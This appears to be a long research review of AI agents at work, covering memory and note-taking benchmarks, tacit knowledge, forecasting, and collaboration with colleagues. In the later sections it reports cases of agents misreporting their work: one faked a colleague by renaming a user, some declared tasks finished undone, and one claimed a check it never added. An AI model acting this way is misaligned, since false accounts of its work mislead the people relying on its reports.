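| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. It did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it on the same model at the same price. The test also favours plain context, because each sequence has only tens of tasks and much of the history fits in the context window, whereas a year of work would not fit.

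The top system made clear gains in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but almost none in poker, disease studies or software engineering. The software result is the most relevant to programmers' jobs, though the gain may be small partly because an agent can learn a lot by rereading the code, even without a memory.

Newer models keep better notes. Anthropic ran the database task with a fresh session for every question and a folder of notes that carried over. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 5 was the first model to record a failure, guess the cause, test the guess and write down a rule. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also did all four. They scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory but slightly higher without it, so memory helped them, if anything, a little less.

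How much memory appears to help also depends on the choice of tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones. They compared these with ordinary sequences, which had no guaranteed overlap. They wanted to measure separately how well an agent picks up new lessons and how reliably it reuses old ones, and to see whether either carries over to tasks outside the sequence. The designed sequences showed clear differences in how well memory systems picked up lessons. On the ordinary sequences and the outside tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. An agent that handles similar insurance claims all day should therefore gain more from its notes than one whose assignments have little in common.

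Some memory is still usually better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every memory set-up beat the same scaffold without memory. But adding a separate memory system to a scaffold that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, working through the tasks in order generally helped, though the gain varied widely between models and fields.

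### Choosing what to record

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how well Claude models choose what to remember. In one example, the models played the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players collect badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and had written 413 files in 225 folders, while Fable 5 had four badges and ten files.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met. The game kept changing, so the files went out of date, and the model spent more and more time on them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move. Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and rules it had tested, and left out anything the screen would show, such as how much money it had. The comparison shows that models have become better at choosing what to record, but not how much this helped, because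 Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have got further with any notes.

A different Anthropic experiment is more informative because it changed only the instructions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory when they were told to record only failures. They did better when they were told in general terms that a memory folder was available.

An agent could also keep complete logs and search them when a question comes up, instead of choosing what to save. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) reports that this beat specialised systems on the main memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing for strong models. Kumar writes for Hatchery, which has a product to sell. *Agentics* (theahura, 2026), however, reports that in practice searching old session transcripts gave "zero performance benefit" on software tasks when agents had other sources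 of context. theahura's company had built a product on the idea, so this finding went against the writer's own interest. The two results may be compatible, because memory benchmarks test recall of earlier sessions, whereas a programmer mostly needs to know how the software works now, which the code already shows.

### Finding it again

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. An agent works through 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. Rules often return after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The agent gets one penalty point for each worked example it asks for and each wrong answer, and 16 if it fails. An agent that remembered a rule perfectly would get no penalty points when the rule came back.

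GLM-5.3 Flash, an inexpensive model, solved nearly every puzzle. After encountering every rule, it still used about 2.2 points per solved puzzle, compared with 2.8 for a copy whose memory the researchers wiped each time. It had written down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but its scaffold showed it only six notes per puzzle, chosen without information about which puzzle was coming. The right rule was among them only 40 of 154 times. A simple program that stored the worked examples and replayed them for free saved more points than the agent's notes did.

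GPT-6 Luna did no better in any of three scaffolds. One kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which the agent never did. Another loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that did not affect the cost.

The researchers then told the agents to write a small program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it. On new puzzles with familiar rules, this cut GLM's costs by 74% and GPT-6 Luna's by 62% to 72%. The models could already do this, but someone who understood the work had to tell them what a useful note would look like. Most of these runs used fairly small models, and the strongest models might need less instruction.

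Some models also don't reliably read their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score in Anthropic's tests from 0.364 to 0.641.

Finding the right note gets harder as a firm's files pile up. Anthropic had Claude build a wiki of linked summary pages for about 350,000 files from a software company it had bought. After 128 sessions of work, Claude met 48% of the marking criteria on 25 questions using the wiki alone, 53% using search alone and 61% using both. On another set of questions, about company mergers, many of them needing facts from several documents, the wiki raised the score from 73% to 87%. It made no clear difference where the answer was in a single document.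 In one case the wiki was nearly twice as long as the documents it summarised.

Notes can also make agents perform worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a lesson from one type of code repair could interfere with another type. Showing agents only the lessons from the same type of task raised their average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, agents that used one shared memory for all tasks did slightly worse than agents that never updated their memory.

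### Revising a wrong belief

Out-of-date notes can be worse than no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Asawa and colleagues saw a related problem in the database task, where models formed wrong beliefs early and kept them even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

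*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed an agent that had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games and saved what it learned as notes and small programs. When the game changed, the agent started a separate section of memory without reconciling the new facts with the old ones, and its old beliefs then hindered it. The only repair that worked was to turn a value the agent had fixed inside a program into an input it had to supply each time. This forced the agent to look at the current game, which a written note cannot do.

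Dreaming can catch some of these mistakes. In *Pokémon Red*, Claude's notes placed a landmark building east of a mountain when it was to the west. With this error in its notes, Claude fell down the same one-way slope three times, wrote that it should stop, and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes. Claude compared them with the record of the session, corrected the location and later reached the city.

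This is only one case, and it had a reliable record to check against. If a client changes their mind in a phone call that nobody writes down, rereading the old sessions will confirm the old preference. An employee could also miss the change, but is more likely to have been on the call.

### Do the weights have to keep changing?

Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, thinks that stopping a model's learning after training is a basic mistake. "All learning is continual," he says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with his former student and Oak Lab co-founder. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating from its own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable"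 with methods they have developed.

The puzzle experiment gives them some support. Lenton and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations the small model reached. On familiar rules, this cut its costs by 57%, compared with 34% when GLM wrote notes for it and both models had expert instructions. On new rules, training still cut costs by 29%, because it had made the model better at solving puzzles in general. None of the note-taking methods produced a measurable saving on new rules, since the notes recorded how to solve particular puzzles.

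Part of that improvement came from learning to use the scaffold. Before training, the small model solved 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the scaffold but 31 in a plain loop without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the scaffold. The rise from 31 to about 50 is therefore a fairer measure of what it learned about puzzles. When two users shared one model and it trained on twice as many kinds of puzzle, the saving on unfamiliar rules rose to 40%. Sharing the model among four users did not increase the saving further.

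However, the small model learned by copying a stronger one, which is not the kind of learning Sutton and Javed have in mind. A firm that already uses the strongest model available has no better model to copy. The researchers also tried methods that don't need a stronger model, including a form of the self-distillation that Patel hopes will let models learn on the job. These failed, but they were first attempts with a small model and only 200 puzzles, so they don't show that such methods can't work.

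Training and notes can also work together. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, which sells this kind of training, gave models a fixed set of notes and rewarded them for answering questions accurately and cheaply. It then tested them on new questions about an invented law firm, an invented office-supplies business and Engram's own internal documents. The trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models using the same notes without training. The training cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes.

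The models had mostly learned which notes to open and when to check the original document. They were still ahead of untrained models after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. This counts somewhat against the view that weights must keep changing, since one round of training was enough while the notes supplied new facts. Sutton and Javed could fairly reply that edits to one company's files are a small change compared with what a worker meets over a career. Engram's method also needs a supply of questions whose answers somebody can mark, which few departments already have.

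### What firms can buy

Commercial systems mostly revise the text a model works from rather than its weights. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes one such system. Foundry collects records of an agent's work, experts' comments on those records and test results. An optimiser then proposes and ranks changes to the agent's instructions, its skills or the choice of model. The optimiser and the option to train a model were still previews in November. Anthropic has offered dreaming to business customers since May, also as a preview at first. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that customers can let it update the notes automatically or review each change first.

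With either product, an agent can retain facts about a firm's systems, procedures that have worked and explicit corrections. Of the agent's three weaknesses, failing to find a note looks the easiest to fix, because the scaffold that showed the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions had an ordinary design fault. Each generation of Claude has been better at choosing what to record. Agents show less sign of progress in revising beliefs, and an employer may not notice the problem until an agent has followed an outdated note for weeks. Reviewing every change to the notes would catch some of these errors, but only if the reviewer knows the job well enough to see that a note is wrong.

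## Can models acquire judgement that nobody has written down?

A notes file can hold only what an agent or a person has put into words, and experienced workers often can't explain the most useful part of what they know. An editor, for example, may cut a paragraph without having any rule for cutting it. Models can also learn from examples, which can contain judgement that nobody has stated. Whether a model can learn that judgement depends on whether it leaves a record, and whether anything in the record separates good decisions from bad ones.

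### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for instance, but can't say how they do it.

In 2014 the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. Before a conventional computer can do a task, a programmer has to write down every step. People can state the steps of bookkeeping or data entry, so software replaced a lot of that work. Autor argued that tasks are hard to program when people can't state the steps. One of his examples was writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do routinely.

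Programmers had tried to get round the problem by asking experts for their rules. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which ran on hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews. They helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but had little commercial success. Polanyi's remark suggests that this was partly because the experts could tell the interviewers only part of what they knew.

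### What programmers know about a program

Programming may depend on tacit knowledge even though the code states exactly what the computer will do. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming was a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents were secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the business it serves and why each part is the way it is. They can also see where a new feature belongs.

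Naur described a team that had written a compiler and a second team that wanted to extend it. The second team had the code, full documentation and advice from the first, but several of its proposals would have ruined the design because they overlooked what the existing structure could already do. The first team saw this at once and found simple solutions. Years later, additions by other programmers working without the first team's guidance had made the original design ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone.

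A model that sees only the code is in the second team's position. It can work out what the program does, but not which alternatives the programmers rejected or which odd-looking line exists to satisfy one customer. If Naur is right, the model's changes will often work but fit the design badly. The Bun port doesn't test this prediction, because a translation keeps the old design and Sumner, who had the theory of the program, supervised the work.

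Naur's argument probably overstates the problem for models. A model may have learned much of what the second team missed from the code of the many compilers in its training data. Old bug reports and discussions also record some of the programmers' reasons, but a model can't recover the reasons that nobody recorded.

Naur advised that a new team should usually rewrite a dead program from scratch. That was expensive in 1985, and agents have made it much cheaper. But an engineer who supervises agents as they write 800,000 lines of code may know far less about the code than someone who wrote it. A firm could end up with a program that works well but that nobody on its staff understands in Naur's sense.

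### Do documents contain only what people can explain?

*Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, argues that tacit knowledge protects workers from full replacement. Generative AI learns from documented data, and the commentary holds that it can't use tacit knowledge until somebody has put that knowledge into words.

The evidence comes from 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work or start a business. The 668 estimates of the programmes' effects varied widely, and measured features such as programme length and the state of the economy explained about 30% of the variation. Brookings suggests that the know-how of the people running the programmes explains some of the rest. That is plausible, but the other 70% is not a measure of tacit knowledge, because it also includes measurement error and everything the researchers didn't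 record. Brookings also quotes a ChatGPT response that the model can't acquire such knowledge as people do, but this is poor evidence, since ChatGPT could produce the same text whether or not it was true.

The main weakness of the argument is its assumption that documents contain only what their writers could explain. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and almost never "an old little lovely house", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A model trained to predict text learns the order from their sentences, even if none of the text it sees states the rule.

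The argument that models cannot acquire unwritten judgement is stronger when the judgement leaves no record. A social worker may see from a client's face that a question should wait until next week, but the case file will show only that the social worker asked the question later. Some files also record decisions without their results, and a model trained on these learns what people usually do, whether or not it works.

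### What support workers learned from a model

Customer-support chats are a good source of tacit knowledge, because the firm keeps the whole conversation and usually knows whether it solved the problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business-software company and its subcontractors. Some workers were given an AI assistant, at different times, and the others worked without it. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and was trained on past support conversations. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could edit or ignore.

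Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of the problems. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more per hour. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled workers hardly gained, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

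Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the best workers' habits and passed them on to the others. Several results fit this explanation. Less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones, and workers who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. The best evidence comes from outages, when workers lost the assistant but remained more productive than they had been before they first used it, especially if they had used it a lot and followed its advice. If the assistant had only done part of their job for them, their productivity should have returned to its old level.

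Some of what the workers learned was ordinary technical information, such as a known fix for a known fault, rather than tacit knowledge. Many workers also improved their English. But nobody had to interview the best workers and turn their answers into rules, which the makers of expert systems had to do.

The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which workers seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data. For the rarest problems, the system sometimes had too little data to suggest anything. Firms also most need an experienced person for these problems, because no procedure covers them.

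A model that learns from the best workers depends on them continuing to solve problems themselves. In this study, these workers increasingly followed the model's suggestions, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the model could then be less effective at solving new problems. Firms that cut junior posts might add to this problem, since fewer people would get the practice that produces good examples.

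A randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba gives less favourable evidence about what such tools pass on. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied support staff who deal with returns, refunds and similar problems on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Some received an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. It made them faster and raised their customer ratings, but had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant therefore seems to have improved customers' experience of the service more than the solutions they received. There may have been little room for better solutions, because Taobao already has fairly standard procedures for these cases.

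Weaker staff again gained most. Customers served by the top fifth of staff, judged by earlier ratings, became less satisfied, and more of them got in touch again. Ni and colleagues found signs that the assistant interrupted a routine that had worked well for these staff, although the results could also mean that its judgement was worse than theirs. Staff at Taobao handle several chats at once, and when the best of them used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat in question and replied more slowly. A better-designed tool might avoid this without any improvement in the model.

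Both tools date from 2023 or earlier, so today's models could probably learn more from the same conversations. The studies can't show whether better models would remove the harm to the best workers, or whether either company eventually needed fewer people.

### When the right answer keeps changing

In 1998, the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave a different reason for thinking that some skills are hard for machines to acquire. They distinguished mimeomorphic actions, which people do the same way each time, from polimorphic actions, whose right form depends on a social group that keeps changing it. A machine can copy a mimeomorphic action. Writing a sincere love letter is polimorphic, because a letter that follows a known formula no longer seems sincere.

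Office work includes many polimorphic tasks, such as apologising to customers for a fault. The first company to apologise in plain, frank language may win its customers back. Once every company apologises in the same words, customers read them as a template, and a good press officer has to find something else. A model trained on last year's successful apologies would have learned a style that is going out of date. It could read this week's news before writing, but it would still have to sense what readers are tired of.

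Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a group's taste people can state. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rejected, voted on or given prizes to, in seven fields: programming, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. For each of 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes, they built three kinds of predictor:

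- The first used only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether a change to some code passes its tests.
- The second added criteria written in words, such as whether a paper makes the right comparisons, which a language model scored.
- The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and on what people had decided about them.

A predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer, so 0.5 is guessing. The share of the preference that stated criteria capture is

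(score with stated criteria − 0.5) / (score after direct training − 0.5)

In predicting votes on short stories on Reddit, stated criteria scored 0.665 and a directly trained model scored 0.792. Chance would score 0.5, so the criteria captured about 57% of the trained model's improvement over chance (0.165 / 0.292) and missed the other 43%.

On average, written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in programming, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and the judging of research papers. On some programming tasks, however, they missed as much as 28%. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected. On a website for mathematics questions, checks of correctness were hardly better than guessing at predicting which answer the asker would accept, while written criteria such as brevity and clear reasoning did better.

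The gap remained when the researchers allowed for criteria they might not have found. They kept searching until new criteria added very little, and estimated the value of those still missing from how often the search turned up new ones. The gap also remained when they tried better wording and stronger judges. It tended to be larger where more people had taken part in each decision, though the relationship was only moderate. This fits the idea that a group can share a taste that none of its members could write down.

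Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself. They speculate that some creative tasks may always be beyond AI, but their measurements can't support this, because the unstated part they measured is by definition something a model had learned from examples. The model was fairly small, with 8 billion weights, and a larger one might learn more.

The results are evidence against relying on stated criteria to teach models judgement, as AI laboratories often do when they train with tests and marking schemes. When the two language-model predictors disagreed about which paper researchers would cite more, the directly trained one was right 4.4 times as often as the other. A model that learns only to satisfy a marking scheme could become very good at doing so and still miss what readers like.

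Direct training needs many decisions, however. The tasks averaged at least 67,000 texts each. A magazine editor who judged 20 submissions each working day would need more than 13 years to produce that many examples. A model can therefore learn the taste of a large website much more easily than the taste of one editor. It might need fewer examples from the editor if it had already learned the general taste of the field, but the study did not test this.

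### Will workers hand over what they know?

Firms can also ask their staff how they do their work. Several AI companies now support "agent skills", which are files of instructions, examples and small programs that an agent uses to do a type of work. They are a kind of text memory based on a person's experience instead of the agent's own.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing each worked through a realistic case. In one case, an employee complained about a manager but asked for no formal record. The participants decided what to do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned all this into a skill file, which the participants could correct.

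The researchers told half the participants that other professionals would use the material, and the other half that AI systems would. Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed to share it, compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group. The AI group expected to lose more of their influence as experts, and five of them raised the fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also cared more about getting credit and about being able to correct or withdraw what they had shared.

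This was a small study of simulated work, and participants might have been less willing if their real employer had asked. Still, if three quarters of a department agreed, most firms would have plenty of material. Firms may not always need volunteers, because the model in the customer-support study learned from past conversations.

The quality of the files may be a bigger problem. Participants made few corrections, perhaps because the files were accurate, but people are also unlikely to notice when a file leaves out something they have never put into words. One participant thought the extracted skills would suit simple conversations but "not anything that requires interpreting nuance". Workplace conversations might contain more of that nuance, but they were the material participants in both groups were least willing to share, often because the conversations were private.

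### Predicting what will happen

People use judgement at work to predict what will happen, choose what to work on and notice when a result is wrong. Models are better at some of these than others.

Prediction is the easiest kind of judgement to test. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

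Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters are still people. Most bots are much worse than the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points. A firm that buys an ordinary forecasting bot should not expect it to forecast as well as a professional.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, from a second comparison. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It says that models have not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It argues that good forecasters resist overreacting to prominent news, while an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. It also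 cites Metaculus's finding that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not this summer.

Forecasting tests judgement because forecasters have no rule for how much weight to give a rumour or a historical average. But every question in a forecasting contest eventually gets a clear answer, so developers can find out which methods work. Somebody else has also chosen the questions and worded them precisely, whereas a sales manager has to realise that a client might leave before anyone can estimate how likely that is.

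### Choosing what to work on

The philosopher Ord explains in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* why being able to answer questions well doesn't imply being able to choose them. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond couldn't try them all, because there are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Mathematicians find the important questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the others. A yes-or-no question also contains nearly all the information in the theorem that answers it, since the answer adds only one bit.

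Ord says there is very little evidence on whether models can choose good questions. Nobody has a good test of it, and without one, developers lack a good way to train it. He adds that AI may acquire this ability soon.

Since Ord wrote, a model has solved a much more famous problem, but people had chosen that problem long ago. Patel agrees that the biggest advances in mathematics come from new concepts such as group theory, and that models have been better at finding counterexamples than at creating new theories. He thinks AI laboratories can manage without new theories, and so can many other employers. A payroll clerk rarely chooses a question, so Ord's point applies much more to a research director's job than to the clerk's.

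There is some evidence that models can choose among practical projects. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how the model considered 22 ideas and picked a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them much in return, so nobody knows whether it was a good choice. The model estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

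### Noticing that a result is wrong

Models seem weakest at detecting flaws in their own work that aren't factual errors. Mollick also had Fable 5.2 recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It used other agents to criticise the text and check facts, and neither Mollick nor other AI systems found a major mistake. But the first version was joyless, and after Mollick complained, the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had detected none of them itself.

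Mollick isn't sure whether this shows the model's poor taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. But he had asked at the start for a fun and engaging course, so poor instructions can't fully explain the dull first version. The failed pilot experiment at Epoch was a clearer case, because a model mistook blank answers caused by its own settings for a discovery.

*The Overhang*, an earlier essay by Mollick (2026), gives the example of an accountant who glances at a spreadsheet and knows that something is wrong. Mollick had asked GPT-6 Astra to make a trailer for his book, and it wrote a script, built an animated 3D scene and added voices and music without further instructions. He saw within seconds that the trailer was more ominous than the book. He credits the model with "a kind of judgement and creativity", but he had chosen the project and knew the book well enough to judge the result.

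Employers will have to rely on human staff longest for judging which results are bad. If an agent predicts badly or picks a poor project, a supervisor can look at the result and correct it. If the agent also can't tell which of its results are bad, the supervisor has to check all of them.

Models could learn to notice more mistakes if they had records of people noticing them. Software has plenty of these records because programmers often write their objections next to the code they are reviewing. But an accountant who notices a total that looks wrong usually just corrects it, and the finished spreadsheet doesn't show the mistake.

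## Can a model work as a colleague?

Colleagues do a lot of useful work by talking to each other. An accountant who corrects a wrong total fixes one spreadsheet, but telling the colleague who made the mistake may prevent it next month. Colleagues also settle what somebody wants before anyone spends a week on it, bring up problems while they are still easy to fix, and agree who will do what. Newcomers learn how people really do things, and everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

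Models are very good at conversation, and the best agents now complete most simulated workdays with colleagues. When they fail, it is often because they didn't follow up on a question, didn't keep a promise, or made a decision that was someone else's to make.

### Settling what is wanted

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described conversation as a way of building common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that people share and know they share. A message becomes part of the common ground only when the listener shows that they have understood it, perhaps with a nod, an answer or a question. Speaker and listener continue until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

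Suppose a sales director writes to an analyst, "Can you take the Hartley figures out of the quarterly report?" This could mean deleting the figures or copying them into a separate file, so the analyst asks which. The director wants a separate file to send to Hartley, a client, before a meeting on Thursday. The director adds that it should leave out the discount column, because Hartley doesn't know that other clients pay less. Within a minute, the analyst has clarified the request and also learned about a deadline and a secret they hadn't known to ask about.

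An agent has less reason to ask questions than a human analyst does. If a question takes a minute of the director's time and a wrong guess wastes two hours of the analyst's, the analyst should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 1 in 120. If an agent's wrong guess wastes only the five minutes the director spends reading it, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 1 in 5. The agent could also produce both versions instead of asking. But both would have included the discount column, and nobody could take the file back once Hartley had it.

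Early agents were bad at this kind of exchange. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where they could message colleagues played by language models. The best agent in the first version, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. One agent asked a colleague whom to meet next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right colleague in the chat program, so it faked it by giving another user that colleague's name.

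Today's agents usually ask the right person, but they often don't get all the information they need. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) put coding agents in simulated engineering departments with 26 colleagues, each of whom knew only part of what the software had to do. Claude Opus 5.5 took 93% of its first questions to the right person, but obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues knew. When a colleague put off answering, agents often didn't ask again. The two best of the eleven models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

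Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, also tried the assignments with all the requirements given from the start. Their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments, so poor questioning was only part of the problem. The agents' reports were also unreliable, since 31% of the requirements they described as finished failed their tests.

### When one partner is an AI

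Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested what happens when an AI takes the place of a human partner. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 976 to work with another person and 1,258 to work with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nobody was told which kind of partner they had, though most people with an agent guessed. Both partners could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but the agent couldn't submit a finished ad.

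People working with an AI agent each produced 50% more ads than people working in pairs. A pair made a third more ads than one person with an agent, but used twice the labour. At these rates, 67 people with agents could produce as many ads as 100 people in pairs. Raters preferred the text of the ads made with AI, though these texts were more alike, and the images of the ads made by pairs. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no clear difference in performance between ads made with AI and ads made by pairs.

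The experiment can't show how much the agent contributed, because nobody worked alone. If two strangers slow each other down, pairing people with an agent that did nothing could still have raised the output per person. Ju and Aral conclude from this and earlier studies that the agent was a partial substitute for a second person, which seems reasonable.

With an AI partner, the share of people's messages that were social or emotional fell from roughly 58% to 47%. The number of such messages probably didn't fall, because people sent the agent 56% more messages in total. They gave it more instructions and suggestions, and spent less of the conversation on apologies for delays and encouragement.

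The change may have done no harm for this task. Human pairs that spent more of their conversation on social messages tended to produce more, while teams with an AI that did so tended to produce less. But Ju and Aral did not assign people a way of talking, so these are only correlations. People may have started chatting because the work was going badly.

The harm from less social talk would appear later. People find it easier to admit a mistake to a colleague they know well, or to tell them their plan won't work. Strangers who share one 40-minute task and won't work together again have little use for that trust. They also have little expertise to pass on, whereas colleagues pass on theirs partly through casual talk. *AI Combines, Humans Socialise* (Benkeltoum, 2026) studied a business game for engineering students, in which only two sessions used AI. It found that AI helped students combine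 written material, but that they still learned unwritten practice from one another and their instructors.

### Coding agents in pairs

Agents also have trouble working with one another. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked two coding agents to add different features to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, but couldn't see each other's code. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. In about three quarters of the 652 tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflicted, so the agents had to coordinate.

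The five models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures in detail:

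- In 42%, an agent carried on as if its partner weren't doing what the partner had clearly said it was doing.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't there.
- In 26%, the communication itself failed, for example because an agent ignored a direct question.

Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Successful pairs also named files and line numbers and confirmed who would do what. A manager could require all of this in the instructions, but the researchers found that better prompts helped only a little.

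The models are now more than a year old, and the researchers did not test human pairs. Two programmers who couldn't see each other's work would also make mistakes, although most would probably answer a direct question. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents lost track of their roles and shared plans. The four models tested were all small or old, and the best completed 52% of the tasks.

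### A day at the office

Two recent tests with newer models come closer to ordinary office work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) gives an agent a simulated nine-hour day in a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and runs a project with steps only its colleagues can carry out. New events keep changing what is most urgent. A day counts as a success only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing the rules forbid.

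Of the 18 models, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6% of the 56 days without a failure, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 55.4%. Thirteen models completed less than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete a five-day week without a failure about one time in six. That is a strict standard, since plenty of employees forget something during a week. But an employee usually notices or hears about the mistake and corrects it the next day, which a test of single days can't measure.

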